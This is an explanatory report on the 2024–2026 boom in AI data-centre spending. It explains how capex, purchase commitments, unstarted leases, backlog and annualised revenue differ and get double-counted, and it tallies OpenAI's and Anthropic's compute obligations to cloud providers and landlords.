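# The AI Data-Centre Spending Boom of 2024–2026 and Its Dependence on a Few Model Developers

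## Who pays whom, and what do the figures measure?

Between 2024 and 2026, a few large technology companies multiplied their spending on data centres, the buildings full of servers where artificial-intelligence models are trained and run. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. These companies and their rivals have also signed contracts that run into the 2030s and beyond. Much of the demand behind those contracts comes from two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenue must grow very quickly to cover what they have promised to pay.

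Newspaper totals for the boom run to hundreds of billions of dollars and mix money that companies have spent, money they have promised and money they expect to receive. Newspapers also often report the same money under a contract twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller.

### The payment chain

The money comes first from users, such as businesses that write software with an AI model and people with monthly subscriptions. They pay model developers, the companies that train frontier AI models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that businesses that pay according to how much they use supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave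 with little or no notice.

The developers rent most of their compute, the processing capacity that runs their models. The largest cloud providers they rent from are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle. They also rent from smaller, specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nscale, which mainly rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them. These contracts bind the developers much more tightly than the developers' own contracts bind their customers. Anthropic, for example, must pay much of its cloud bill however little computing it uses.

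The cloud providers then spend the money on equipment, buildings and power. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of the technical infrastructure that Alphabet owns, and the rest is land, buildings and related assets (Alphabet, 2026). Nvidia designs most of the chips. Alphabet designs its own, called TPUs, with help from the chip company Broadcom, and in 2026 it began selling complete TPU systems to outside customers. Cloud providers can build or lease their buildings, and they buy electricity under supply contracts, which in Alphabet's case last from two to 26 years.

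Real arrangements are less orderly than this. Microsoft rents capacity from Nscale. Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds mainly for its own services but also rents from CoreWeave. Anthropic has leased one Kentucky campus directly from TeraWulf, a data-centre owner, instead of going through a cloud provider. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building sites for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas. A subscriber's dollar may pass through two cloud providers before it reaches a chipmaker, and each payment along the way falls under a contract that one of the companies can announce.

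### Six figures that headlines confuse

The rules in the table come from the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), the rulebook for US company accounts. Auditors check annual accounts in full but only review quarterly ones, and most of the 2026 figures come from quarterly accounts.

| Figure | Who reports it | Rule | Past or future money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (capex) | The buyer | Cash-flow statement, ASC 230 | Past |
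| Free cash flow | The company that earns and spends the cash | None; simple subtraction | Past |
| Purchase commitment | The buyer | ASC 440 and stock-market rules, with wide latitude | Future payments |
| Lease not yet commenced | The tenant | ASC 842 | Future payments |
| Backlog | The seller | ASC 606 | Future revenue |
| Annualised revenue | The seller | None | Recent past, scaled up |

**Capital expenditure** is the money a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. The company spreads the cost over each asset's useful life as depreciation, so profit falls gradually rather than all at once. Delivery and payment can fall in different periods. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had recorded but not yet paid for $16.2 billion of property and equipment purchases, up from $8.9 billion six months earlier.

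**Free cash flow** is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $39.1 billion and its capex was $44.9 billion, so its free cash flow was about minus $5.8 billion. Its net income for the same quarter was $112.1 billion, but most of that was an unrealised gain on shares it held, which brought in no cash.

A **purchase commitment** is a contractual promise to buy goods or services in future. The buyer has no asset or debt to record until the supplier delivers, so until then the commitment appears only outside the balance sheet. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a guide from the newsletter Second Order, shows that companies count these commitments differently. For 30 September 2026, Alphabet reported $802.1 billion for contracts with more than a year to run, and $924.4 billion when it included other commitments,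 mainly open purchase orders. Where price or volume can vary, Alphabet counts the contractual maximum, whereas Amazon and Meta count only the minimum. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel, and Microsoft publishes no total. A ranking of companies by purchase commitments therefore partly reflects how each company counts them.

**A lease not yet commenced** is a signed lease on a building or equipment that the landlord has not handed over. If a company signs in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029, the lease commences in 2029, and until then the company reports it only in a footnote (Sean, 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*). The footnote shows the plain sum of all future payments. At handover the tenant records a smaller debt, because accountants discount later payments. A sum *C* due in *t* years counts as *C*/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the tenant's borrowing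 rate. A billion dollars due in ten years counts as $689 million at 3.8%, the average rate on Alphabet's operating leases, and as $386 million at the 10% that CoreWeave (2026) uses. CoreWeave has $17.0 billion of payments to make on operating leases already under way, and records a debt of $10.05 billion for them.

Sean writes that landlords receive payment only after handover, which is usually true. But Alphabet prepaid $835 million in the first half of 2026 on leases that had not started, and some of CoreWeave's leases require payments during construction. The footnote can also leave out a very large lease. CoreWeave's total of $40.7 billion at the end of March 2026 excluded a sixteen-year lease worth $18.7 billion to $19.6 billion on a 525-megawatt site, because the final rent depends on what the building costs.

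**Backlog**, or remaining performance obligations in accounting terms, is the value of signed customer contracts that the seller has not yet delivered or recognised as revenue. US companies must update the figure in both interim and annual reports, according to Deloitte's *Chapter 15 — Disclosure*. They can omit contracts they expect to fulfil within a year, according to RevenueHub, a reference site on revenue accounting. Alphabet stopped using that exemption in early 2026, which complicates comparisons with its earlier figures. Its backlog, which excludes contracts that customers can cancel, was $519.5 billion at the end of June. The company expected to recognise just over half of that as revenue within two years, if it could deliver the capacity.

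Companies also use "backlog" more loosely. CoreWeave's "revenue backlog" is the accounting figure plus the company's own estimates of further revenue from committed contracts. SB Energy reported a backlog of about $439 billion against 2025 revenue of $213.5 million. In its prospectus, SB Energy calls the backlog figure "a hypothetical estimate", and it expects to recognise only about $1 billion of it within two years, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

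Two measures can also differ because they were taken on different dates. Nscale announced $103.4 billion of contract value at the end of August 2026, while its accounting figures from two months earlier came to $58.4 billion. Between those dates it signed agreements with Anthropic for up to $44.6 billion, nearly the whole difference.

**Annualised revenue** is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than revenue over the past year. Suppose a developer takes in $2 billion in January and its monthly revenue grows by 10% a month. In December it takes in $5.7 billion, which gives annualised revenue of $68 billion, but its revenue for the year is $43 billion. Developers also count revenue differently. On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors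 its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. Weeks earlier, a figure of about $70 billion had circulated. Cape Fear Advisors explain that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to compare the two.

### How firm is a promise?

The firmest promise in this market is a take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer that commits to $10 billion a year and needs only half the capacity still pays $10 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion on such terms. But the seller must deliver the capacity before it is paid, and the contract can't protect it if the buyer runs out of cash.

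*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic rents two computing clusters from SpaceX, the rocket company, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That comes to $15 billion a year, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so the contract commits them to only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, at any time.

"Up to" means the figure is a maximum. The buyer may owe a smaller minimum or nothing, depending on terms that headlines seldom include. Alphabet, for example, has promised a private company $20 billion of funding through 2030, but only if that company meets operational and financial milestones. Meta may owe up to $14.72 billion over five years for cloud capacity, but it will owe less if the provider sells that capacity to someone else. Meta excludes this amount from its main commitments figure.

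An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy more later. A letter of intent describes a deal that two companies hope to sign, normally without binding them to its main terms. A spending target, which listed companies call guidance, is weaker still, because the company has no obligation to anyone to meet it and can change it without breaking a contract. Fitzgerald records that Microsoft lowered its expected full-year capex from $175 billion in July 2026 to $170 billion in October after outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

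### One project, $180 billion of "commitments"

Take an invented case. A model developer signs a five-year, $100 billion take-or-pay contract with a cloud provider. To serve it, the provider orders $60 billion of chips and signs $20 billion of leases on halls that are still under construction. Three disclosures follow:

- The developer reports a purchase commitment of $100 billion.
- The provider reports a purchase commitment of $60 billion.
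- The provider reports leases not yet commenced of $20 billion.

The developer pays the provider $100 billion over five years, and the provider pays $80 billion of that to the chipmaker and the landlords. The remaining $20 billion has to cover electricity, staff, interest and any profit. Adding the two buyers' commitments gives $180 billion, although the project brings in only $100 billion. Including the sellers' side of the same contracts (the provider's $100 billion backlog, the chipmaker's $60 billion of orders and the landlords' $20 billion of future rent) raises the total to $360 billion. Economists who measure national output avoid the same double counting with wheat, flour and bread by counting only what each firm adds. Here the chipmaker and landlords add $80 billion and the provider adds $20 billion, for a total of $100 billion.

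The provider still owes its suppliers $80 billion if the developer stops paying. It must also buy most of the chips before the service can begin, while the developer pays only $20 billion a year. If the developer fails after two years, the provider will have collected $40 billion against obligations of $80 billion. Adding the two commitments to get $180 billion therefore overstates the spending, but the $100 billion figure alone does not show how many companies depend on the contract.

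The same dollars can also appear first as a commitment and later as capex. Amazon has contracts to buy $63.9 billion of property and equipment in 2027. When it pays, that amount will move from the commitments footnote to its 2027 capex, so anyone who adds a forecast of 2027 capex to today's commitments counts it twice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic discloses its purchase and lease obligations as a single sum of $900.9 billion, so adding its leases to that figure would also count them twice.

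Sean's total of about $1.3 trillion is valid because it adds the same kind of commitment, leases not yet commenced, across five tenants. Adding buyers' figures to sellers', or figures from different links of the chain, is not valid. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had a backlog of $98.8 billion and the $40.7 billion of leases not yet commenced. Adding them to get $139.5 billion would be meaningless, because customers owe CoreWeave the first amount and CoreWeave will owe landlords the second. Comparing their dates is more useful. CoreWeave expects to work through its whole backlog within seven years, but the leases run for five to sixteen years from handover, so it will still owe rent on some of these halls long after its current customers' contracts have ended.

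## How much are the large technology companies spending, and how much more have they promised?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $250 billion on capex in 2024, and over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fitzgerald puts their capex at more than $515 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and more than $2 trillion over their whole histories. They therefore spent about a quarter of their all-time total in those nine months.

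The annual figures below are in billions of dollars and come from the companies' own results. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its calendar-year figures are sums of four quarters. Oracle's figures are for its financial years, which end in May. Microsoft's figure for the latest quarter is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
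|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 36 | 79 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 35 | about 45 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 24 | 51 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 19 | 35 |
| Four together | about 250 | about 413 | about 114 | over 210 |
| Oracle (years to May) | 7 | 21 | – | – |

Amazon and Alphabet more than doubled their quarterly spending in a year. Meta's rose by 80%, from $19.37 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2025). Microsoft's rose by only about 30%, though late deliveries may partly explain the smaller increase. Oracle spends far less than the other four, but its capital spending tripled between its 2024 and 2025 financial years. In December 2025 it told investors to expect about $50 billion for the year to May 2026.

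The boom started from a level of spending much lower than that of 2024. In a presentation to investors during a share sale, Alphabet (2026) reported capex of about $31 billion for 2022 and forecast six times as much for 2026. It has since raised that forecast.

Only part of this money goes into AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter capex, or about 65%, and Amazon also pays for warehouses and a delivery network. Alphabet's spending is more concentrated. The company told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went into technical infrastructure, and that about 65% of this infrastructure spending went to servers and network equipment and 35% to data centres. Servers and network equipment made up only about 60% of the technical infrastructure Alphabet owned in June, so the mix is shifting towards equipment that wears out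 sooner. Alphabet generally expects servers to last six years, and data centres between seven and 40.

### How the 2026 forecasts moved

Fitzgerald has collected the four companies' guidance for 2026, again in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
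| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Four together | 630–660 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Nearly all of the increase came before August. Alphabet raised its range twice, first to $180–190 billion and then, in July, to the current $195–205 billion. S&P Global (2026) links the second increase to a shortage of computing capacity, which also led Alphabet to rent capacity from other companies. Meta (2026) began the year with a range of $115–135 billion, raised it to $125–145 billion in the spring, and has since raised only the lower end. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October figures as Fitzgerald.

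The combined forecast of $720–740 billion is less precise than it looks because the companies count capex differently, most of all in how they treat finance leases. A finance lease works much like buying on credit. The tenant uses a building or machine for most of its life and pays in instalments. Alphabet counts only its cash purchases as capex and reports finance-lease payments separately. Meta adds the principal it repays on finance leases each quarter. Microsoft adds the full value of the leased asset when the lease begins, which can make a large difference. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported capex of $34.9 billion but had paid only $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment.

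These definitions can easily mislead readers of Amazon's figures. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion for the third quarter includes finance leases, and his growth rate implies that Amazon spent about $55 billion in the second. Subtracting both from Amazon's $220 billion forecast for 2026 leaves only about $87 billion for the first and fourth quarters combined. The more likely explanation is that the forecast, which Amazon describes as "cash CapEx", leaves out leased assets that Fitzgerald includes, since Amazon's executives have not announced a sharp slowdown in spending. On his broader measure, the four companies could therefore spend more than $740 billion in 2026 without any of them missing its guidance.

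The forecasts also depend on a very large fourth quarter. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it must spend another $63–73 billion by the end of the year to reach its forecast range. Meta must spend $49–59 billion. Each amount would easily be a record for the company, and a delivery delay of a few weeks could push billions of dollars of spending into 2027.

### Forecasts for 2027, and the comparison with GDP

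None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. That would be about 37% above the midpoint of the 2026 range, a growth rate roughly half that of 2026.

The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are the four above, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce had earlier forecast growth of 50% in 2027.

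TrendForce's 2026 forecast is hard to reconcile with the companies' own guidance. Its growth rate implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. The four American companies in the table spent about $413 billion of that, and Oracle and the Chinese companies spent the remaining $50 billion or so. If the four keep to their 2026 guidance, the other five would have to spend $217–237 billion, more than four times as much as in 2025. TrendForce probably either expects the four to exceed their guidance or counts some spending that they leave out. Its $1.5 trillion figure is not directly comparable with the four companies' $720–740 billion because the two cover different groups of companies.

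These sums are easier to compare with earlier booms as shares of national output. US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, was about $29 trillion in 2024 and $31 trillion in 2025, and will probably be about $32 trillion in 2026. The four companies' capex was therefore about 0.9% of GDP in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025, and their guidance implies about 2.3% in 2026. A trillion dollars in 2027 would be about 3%.

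American telephone and internet companies invested a little over 1% of GDP at the height of the telecoms boom in 2000. British railway companies invested about 7% of Britain's GDP in 1847, at the peak of the railway mania. As a share of GDP, the present boom is about twice the size of the telecoms boom and a third the size of the railway mania.

These ratios are rough. The AI figure is too high in some respects, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and spending in other countries, and because much of the equipment the four companies install in the United States is imported and adds nothing directly to US output. It is too low in another, because it leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and every other builder, whereas the railway and telecoms figures cover whole industries. These errors are large enough to make the difference between 2.2% and 2.4% meaningless, but much too small to explain the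 rise from 0.9% in two years.

### More than $3 trillion in promises

Beyond this capex, the four and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in future years, according to a Bloomberg analysis of their filings. Al-Eqtisadiah's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which reports the analysis in Arabic, divides the sum into about $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments and $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet started.

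In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' future data-centre leases at just over $700 billion. Microsoft and Meta had each added nearly $50 billion in a single quarter. The total had almost doubled by the end of October.

The companies have promised very different things. The figures below for Alphabet and Meta are in billions of dollars as of 30 September 2026. Subtracting them from Bloomberg's totals gives a rough figure for the other three companies combined.

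| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet commenced |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924 | 131 |
| Meta | 455 | 356 |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | about 520 | about 810 |
| Five together | about 1,900 | about 1,300 |

Alphabet has mainly promised to buy equipment. It accounts for almost half of the purchase commitments but only a tenth of the leases. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together account for over 60% of the leases, which commit them to renting space that landlords must first build.

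Because all five companies are buyers, adding their promises together avoids the worst of the double counting, but some remains. Meta rents cloud capacity, and if it rents from one of the other four, the total includes both Meta's payments and whatever the provider has promised its own suppliers to serve Meta. The total also includes things that have little to do with data centres, such as consumer devices at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. Microsoft's purchase and construction orders come from its annual report for June, so they miss any growth since then. The $3 trillion also leaves out the five companies' debts and the leases on buildings they already occupy.

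Alphabet has promised the most. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not started. Alphabet's finance chief told investors that leases "and other obligations" come to $152 billion, which implies about $21.5 billion of other obligations. Together with the purchase commitments, that makes $1.08 trillion, about eight times what the company had promised a year earlier.

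Most of this money will buy equipment. In its filing for June, Alphabet reported $707.0 billion of commitments under contracts with more than a year to run. It attributed "the significant majority" to long-term agreements that reserve suppliers' future production of technical infrastructure and of components for its inventory. Alphabet counts parts for the TPU systems it sells as inventory, so some of the $924.4 billion will never appear in its capex. Electricity and content licences make up the rest of the long-term contracts, but Alphabet gives no separate sum for either.

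Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by $113 billion between June and September, more than twice its capex for the quarter. The June total includes only the minimum for contracts whose price or volume can vary. If the September total includes more than the minimum, Alphabet's new commitments in the quarter came to less than $113 billion.

Alphabet has also guaranteed some of other companies' bills for data centres and power equipment. Rijo puts these backstops and guarantees at $98.5 billion in September, up from $51.4 billion in June. Alphabet will owe this money only if another company defaults, so it should not be counted in the $1.08 trillion.

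**Meta** has the next-largest disclosed total. InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report that also draws on Bloomberg, puts it at $825 billion: $355.7 billion of leases that have not yet begun, $454.5 billion of contracts that Meta cannot cancel, and up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same figure for the contracts. Meta may never have to buy the cloud capacity, and without it the firm commitments total about $810 billion.

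Meta's earlier filings show that leases it had signed but that had not yet started totalled $103.8 billion at the end of 2025. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) puts them at $182.9 billion in March, and BTW Media reports $279.0 billion in June. BTW Media also reports that Meta signed another $68 billion in July for leases starting in 2027 and 2028. The July contracts account for most of the increase between June and September.

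In March Meta said its other contracts were mostly for rented cloud capacity, servers, network equipment, data centres and consumer hardware. Because Meta rents cloud capacity, another company will own some of the chips Meta is paying for and will count them in its own capex.

The companies have probably promised to spend more on power than these totals show. Meta has agreements to buy renewable electricity for up to 25 years, but it leaves them out because they set no minimum volume. Alphabet also leaves out power contracts without a minimum, but it includes its take-or-pay energy contracts, which carry substantial fees if it ends them early.

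### When the money falls due

Of the $3 trillion, the purchase commitments fall due fairly soon, but the companies will pay the leases over decades. Comparisons of the total with a single year's capex sometimes wrongly imply that all of it is due soon.

Alphabet had $811.0 billion of purchase commitments in June, of which $200.7 billion was short-term. That is about as much as the company expects to spend on capex in 2026, although some of it will go on inventory, energy and content instead. Alphabet expects to fulfil its supply agreements and content licences by about 2030, but the last of its energy contracts runs until 2054. In June it also had $85.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun. These were due to start between 2026 and 2031 and to run for between one and 26 years.

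Meta's payments are more spread out. Of the $237.7 billion in contracts it had in March, $42.3 billion was due during the rest of 2026 and $47.7 billion in 2027. That left about $148 billion, or 62%, for 2028 and later. The leases could begin as late as 2036 and last up to 30 years, so Meta may still be paying rent on some of these buildings in the 2060s.

If Meta paid its $355.7 billion in leases evenly over 20 years, it would owe about $18 billion a year, compared with capex of $135–145 billion in 2026. That is affordable for a company that took in $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter. If demand disappoints, though, Meta can cut next year's capex but not the rent on leases it has signed.

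Leasing can also keep much of a project's cost out of capex. Fitzgerald describes two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that will together cost about $41 billion to build. Meta owns 20% of each and has committed to pay that share of the cost, about $8 billion. Other investors pay the rest, and Meta will rent the finished buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Most of the $41 billion will therefore not appear in Meta's capex during construction. As companies arrange more projects this way, capex becomes a less complete measure of what they are building.

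### Why promised capacity arrives late

In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex guidance by $5 billion, blaming late "third party capacity deliveries". Microsoft rents data-centre halls and computing clusters from other companies, and if the contract is a finance lease, it records the capex only when the supplier hands the capacity over. If a supplier misses a December handover, the spending moves into 2027. Most of the $5 billion has probably been delayed this way, so the cut is weak evidence that Microsoft wants less computing.

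A data centre needs a building, chips, cooling, memory, network equipment, transformers and a large supply of electricity, and it can't open until all of them are ready. In the United States a utility can take years to connect a very large new site to the grid. A developer can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, but manufacturers of gas turbines and large transformers already have years of orders to fill. In the autumn of 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the company was no longer short of chips and had some it could not plug in, because it lacked finished buildings with power.

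Alphabet has been spending money to get around the same obstacles. In March 2026 it bought Intersect, a renewable-energy developer, for $5.9 billion, partly to get data centres and their power supply running sooner. By June it had guaranteed up to $7.6 billion for energy suppliers so that they could order equipment that takes a long time to arrive. In June it also signed a $5.8 billion short-term lease that would start the next quarter. The lease is probably for computing, which would suggest that Alphabet could not wait for its own buildings.

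Alphabet's accounts also show that a large part of its spending had not yet produced any computing by June 2026. The value of its assets not yet in service rose from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $122.8 billion in June 2026. Over the same six months, the technical infrastructure it had in use grew by $43.5 billion, almost the same amount. Some of the rise in unused assets is normal, since any company that builds faster each year will have more unfinished buildings and uninstalled servers, so the figures can't show how late any project is running.

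Shortages also help explain why commitments have grown so much faster than spending. When a company expects chips or memory to run short, it orders earlier and for more years ahead to secure supply before its competitors do. Its purchase commitments then rise even if it plans no more data centres than before. Shortages raise prices too, so some of the extra capex pays for more expensive components rather than more computing capacity.

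A delay in finishing a data hall costs the tenant little directly, since rent usually starts only at handover. But a cloud provider that has already bought chips for the hall cannot use them or charge customers for the computing they would have provided. Meanwhile, the chips lose value as newer ones come out.

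## What has OpenAI promised to buy?

Cloud providers and landlords are building much of this capacity for OpenAI. The company has no public prospectus and has never published a list of its contracts, so anyone adding up what it owes has to rely on its announcements, its suppliers' filings and press reports.

The most useful total is $730.4 billion, which AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives for November 2026. It covers OpenAI's signed computing contracts at face value, using the maximum wherever a contract has one, and excludes building leases and agreements to buy chips. Larger totals, including the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited in late 2025, mix contracts with targets and outline agreements.

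### From Stargate to $1.4 trillion

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years, according to Infomarine's *SB Energy Lands $1 Billion From OpenAI and SoftBank*. The sum was an investment target for a group of companies, and the partners published no contract for the full amount, though OpenAI (2026) calls the plan a "commitment". OpenAI has since used the Stargate name for many of the sites it rents, including Oracle's, so adding the $500 billion to the later contracts would count some of the money twice.

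In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, costing about $1.4 trillion. He soon added that the commitment covered eight years. Gigawatts here measure the power that data centres can draw. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that one gigawatt would supply a city the size of San Francisco and puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion or more. Altman's figures work out at about $47 billion per gigawatt, so the $1.4 trillion looks more like a capacity target multiplied by a building cost than a sum of signed contracts.

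Analysts who added up individual agreements got a slightly lower total. PitchBook (2026), a financial-data company, listed OpenAI's obligations by supplier in April 2026: $350 billion to Broadcom, $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon, $100 billion to Nvidia, $90 billion to AMD and $22.4 billion to CoreWeave. These add up to $1.25 trillion, but PitchBook's text gives $1.15 trillion, probably because it uses an older figure for Amazon, whose contract grew by $100 billion in February.

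About $540 billion of the $1.25 trillion is for the three chip companies, and this is by far the least reliable part of the total, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom announced their deals in gigawatts and did not publish prices. PitchBook's figures imply $35 billion per gigawatt for Broadcom's chips and $15 billion for AMD's. The $100 billion for Nvidia matches the amount Nvidia had offered to invest in OpenAI and is not a price for chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Can the debt fueling the new wave of AI infrastructure buildouts* (2025) gives that offer as up to $100 billion.

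The chip agreements may also overlap with the cloud contracts. OpenAI's rent to Oracle has to cover the cost of the Nvidia chips that Oracle installs. If some of Nvidia's ten gigawatts were installed in Oracle's data centres, the same chips would be counted twice in the total.

### The main agreements

The first five agreements in the table are the computing contracts that make up AIStockWire's $730.4 billion total. The Cerebras figure is that total minus the other four contracts.

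| Supplier | Date | Term | Sum or capacity | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July 2025 | Five years, from 2027 | $300 billion | Cancellation terms not public |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | Not public | $250 billion | Cancellation terms not public |
| Amazon | November 2025, enlarged February 2026 | Seven years, then eight for the enlargement | $138 billion | Cancellation terms not public |
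| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Several years | Up to $22.4 billion | Partly cancellable |
| Cerebras | January 2026, later enlarged | Several years | About $20 billion | Partly cancellable |
| SB Energy | January and August 2026 | 20 years in Ohio | About $430 billion of rent | Most of the buildings not started |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | From 2026 | At least 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent, since overtaken |
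| AMD | October 2025 | From late 2026 | 6 gigawatts | No published price |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | Late 2026 to 2029 | 10 gigawatts | Announced as a term sheet, with no published price |

A term sheet is an outline agreement, much like a letter of intent.

The Oracle contract is OpenAI's largest for computing. PitchBook reports that it requires $60 billion a year from 2027, which is $300 billion spread evenly over five years. A second note from PitchBook (2026) shows OpenAI's committed computing bill rising from $15 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. The two figures for 2027 can't both be right, because the Oracle payment alone would exceed the whole bill. A gradual rise is more likely, since Oracle has to deliver capacity before it can charge for it. But the second note's figure for 2026 looks too low, because OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, as reported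 in The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026), show a bill of $17 billion from Microsoft alone.

At the 2025 rate of $17 billion a year, OpenAI would need almost 15 years to spend the $250 billion in its Microsoft contract, even if the whole 2025 bill was for computing. Neither company has published the contract's length. If it is ten years or less, OpenAI must buy from Microsoft much faster than it did in 2025.

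### Twenty years of rent in Ohio

AIStockWire's total leaves out OpenAI's largest promise by face value. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy will build, own and operate. Kirkland & Ellis, SB Energy's law firm, says in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) that the campus will have ten gigawatts of power, of which OpenAI's computers will use eight. Cooling and other equipment will use the rest. The deal consists of 17 leases, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI will also rent a smaller SB Energy campus in Milam County, Texas.

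Latitude Media (2026) puts the data-centre rent in SB Energy's $439 billion backlog at $430 billion. OpenAI has taken more than 99% of the contracted data-centre capacity, so $430 billion is also a fair estimate of what it has promised to pay. Adding this rent to the computing contracts brings OpenAI's total to about $1.16 trillion. The total in PitchBook's text is similar, at $1.15 trillion, but only by coincidence, because PitchBook counts chips and leaves out these leases.

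Very little of the rent is due soon. *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, by Zitron, a fierce critic of the industry, takes the timetable from SB Energy's prospectus. After the $1 billion due in the first two years, the company expects to recognise $12 billion in years three and four, $30 billion in years five and six, $39 billion in years seven and eight, and $357 billion after that. So about 81% of the money is due more than eight years from now.

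The rent doesn't cover chips either. SB Energy supplies the building and equipment up to the racks, and its customers provide the servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). OpenAI will have to buy or rent those separately. However, SB Energy gave OpenAI rights to buy its shares, valued at $5.5 billion in June 2026, which SB Energy will account for as a discount on the rent, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026).

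It is uncertain how much of the campus SB Energy will build. When it filed for a share sale in September, it had no operating data centre and had not started construction in Ohio. Latitude Media expects nothing there to open before 2028. The gas power plant that the campus needs belongs to a separate project, which at that point had no financing. In November, Pike County (2026) was still asking residents to comment on its terms with SB Energy. Those terms allow up to 17 buildings, and most of the payments to the county depend on how many SB Energy completes. Rent normally starts only at handover, so OpenAI may owe much less than $430 billion.

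### Agreements that changed or slipped

Of OpenAI's agreements, the one with Nvidia changed the most. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent for at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, under which Nvidia would invest in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use. Two months after the announcement, Nvidia told its shareholders that it might never sign a definitive contract. The US senator Elizabeth Warren, however, described the letter of intent as an agreement to purchase the capacity when she wrote to OpenAI. By February 2026 Nvidia was instead close to a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, Reuters reported. Some of the ten gigawatts may still be built in Ohio, where Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier of computing equipment.

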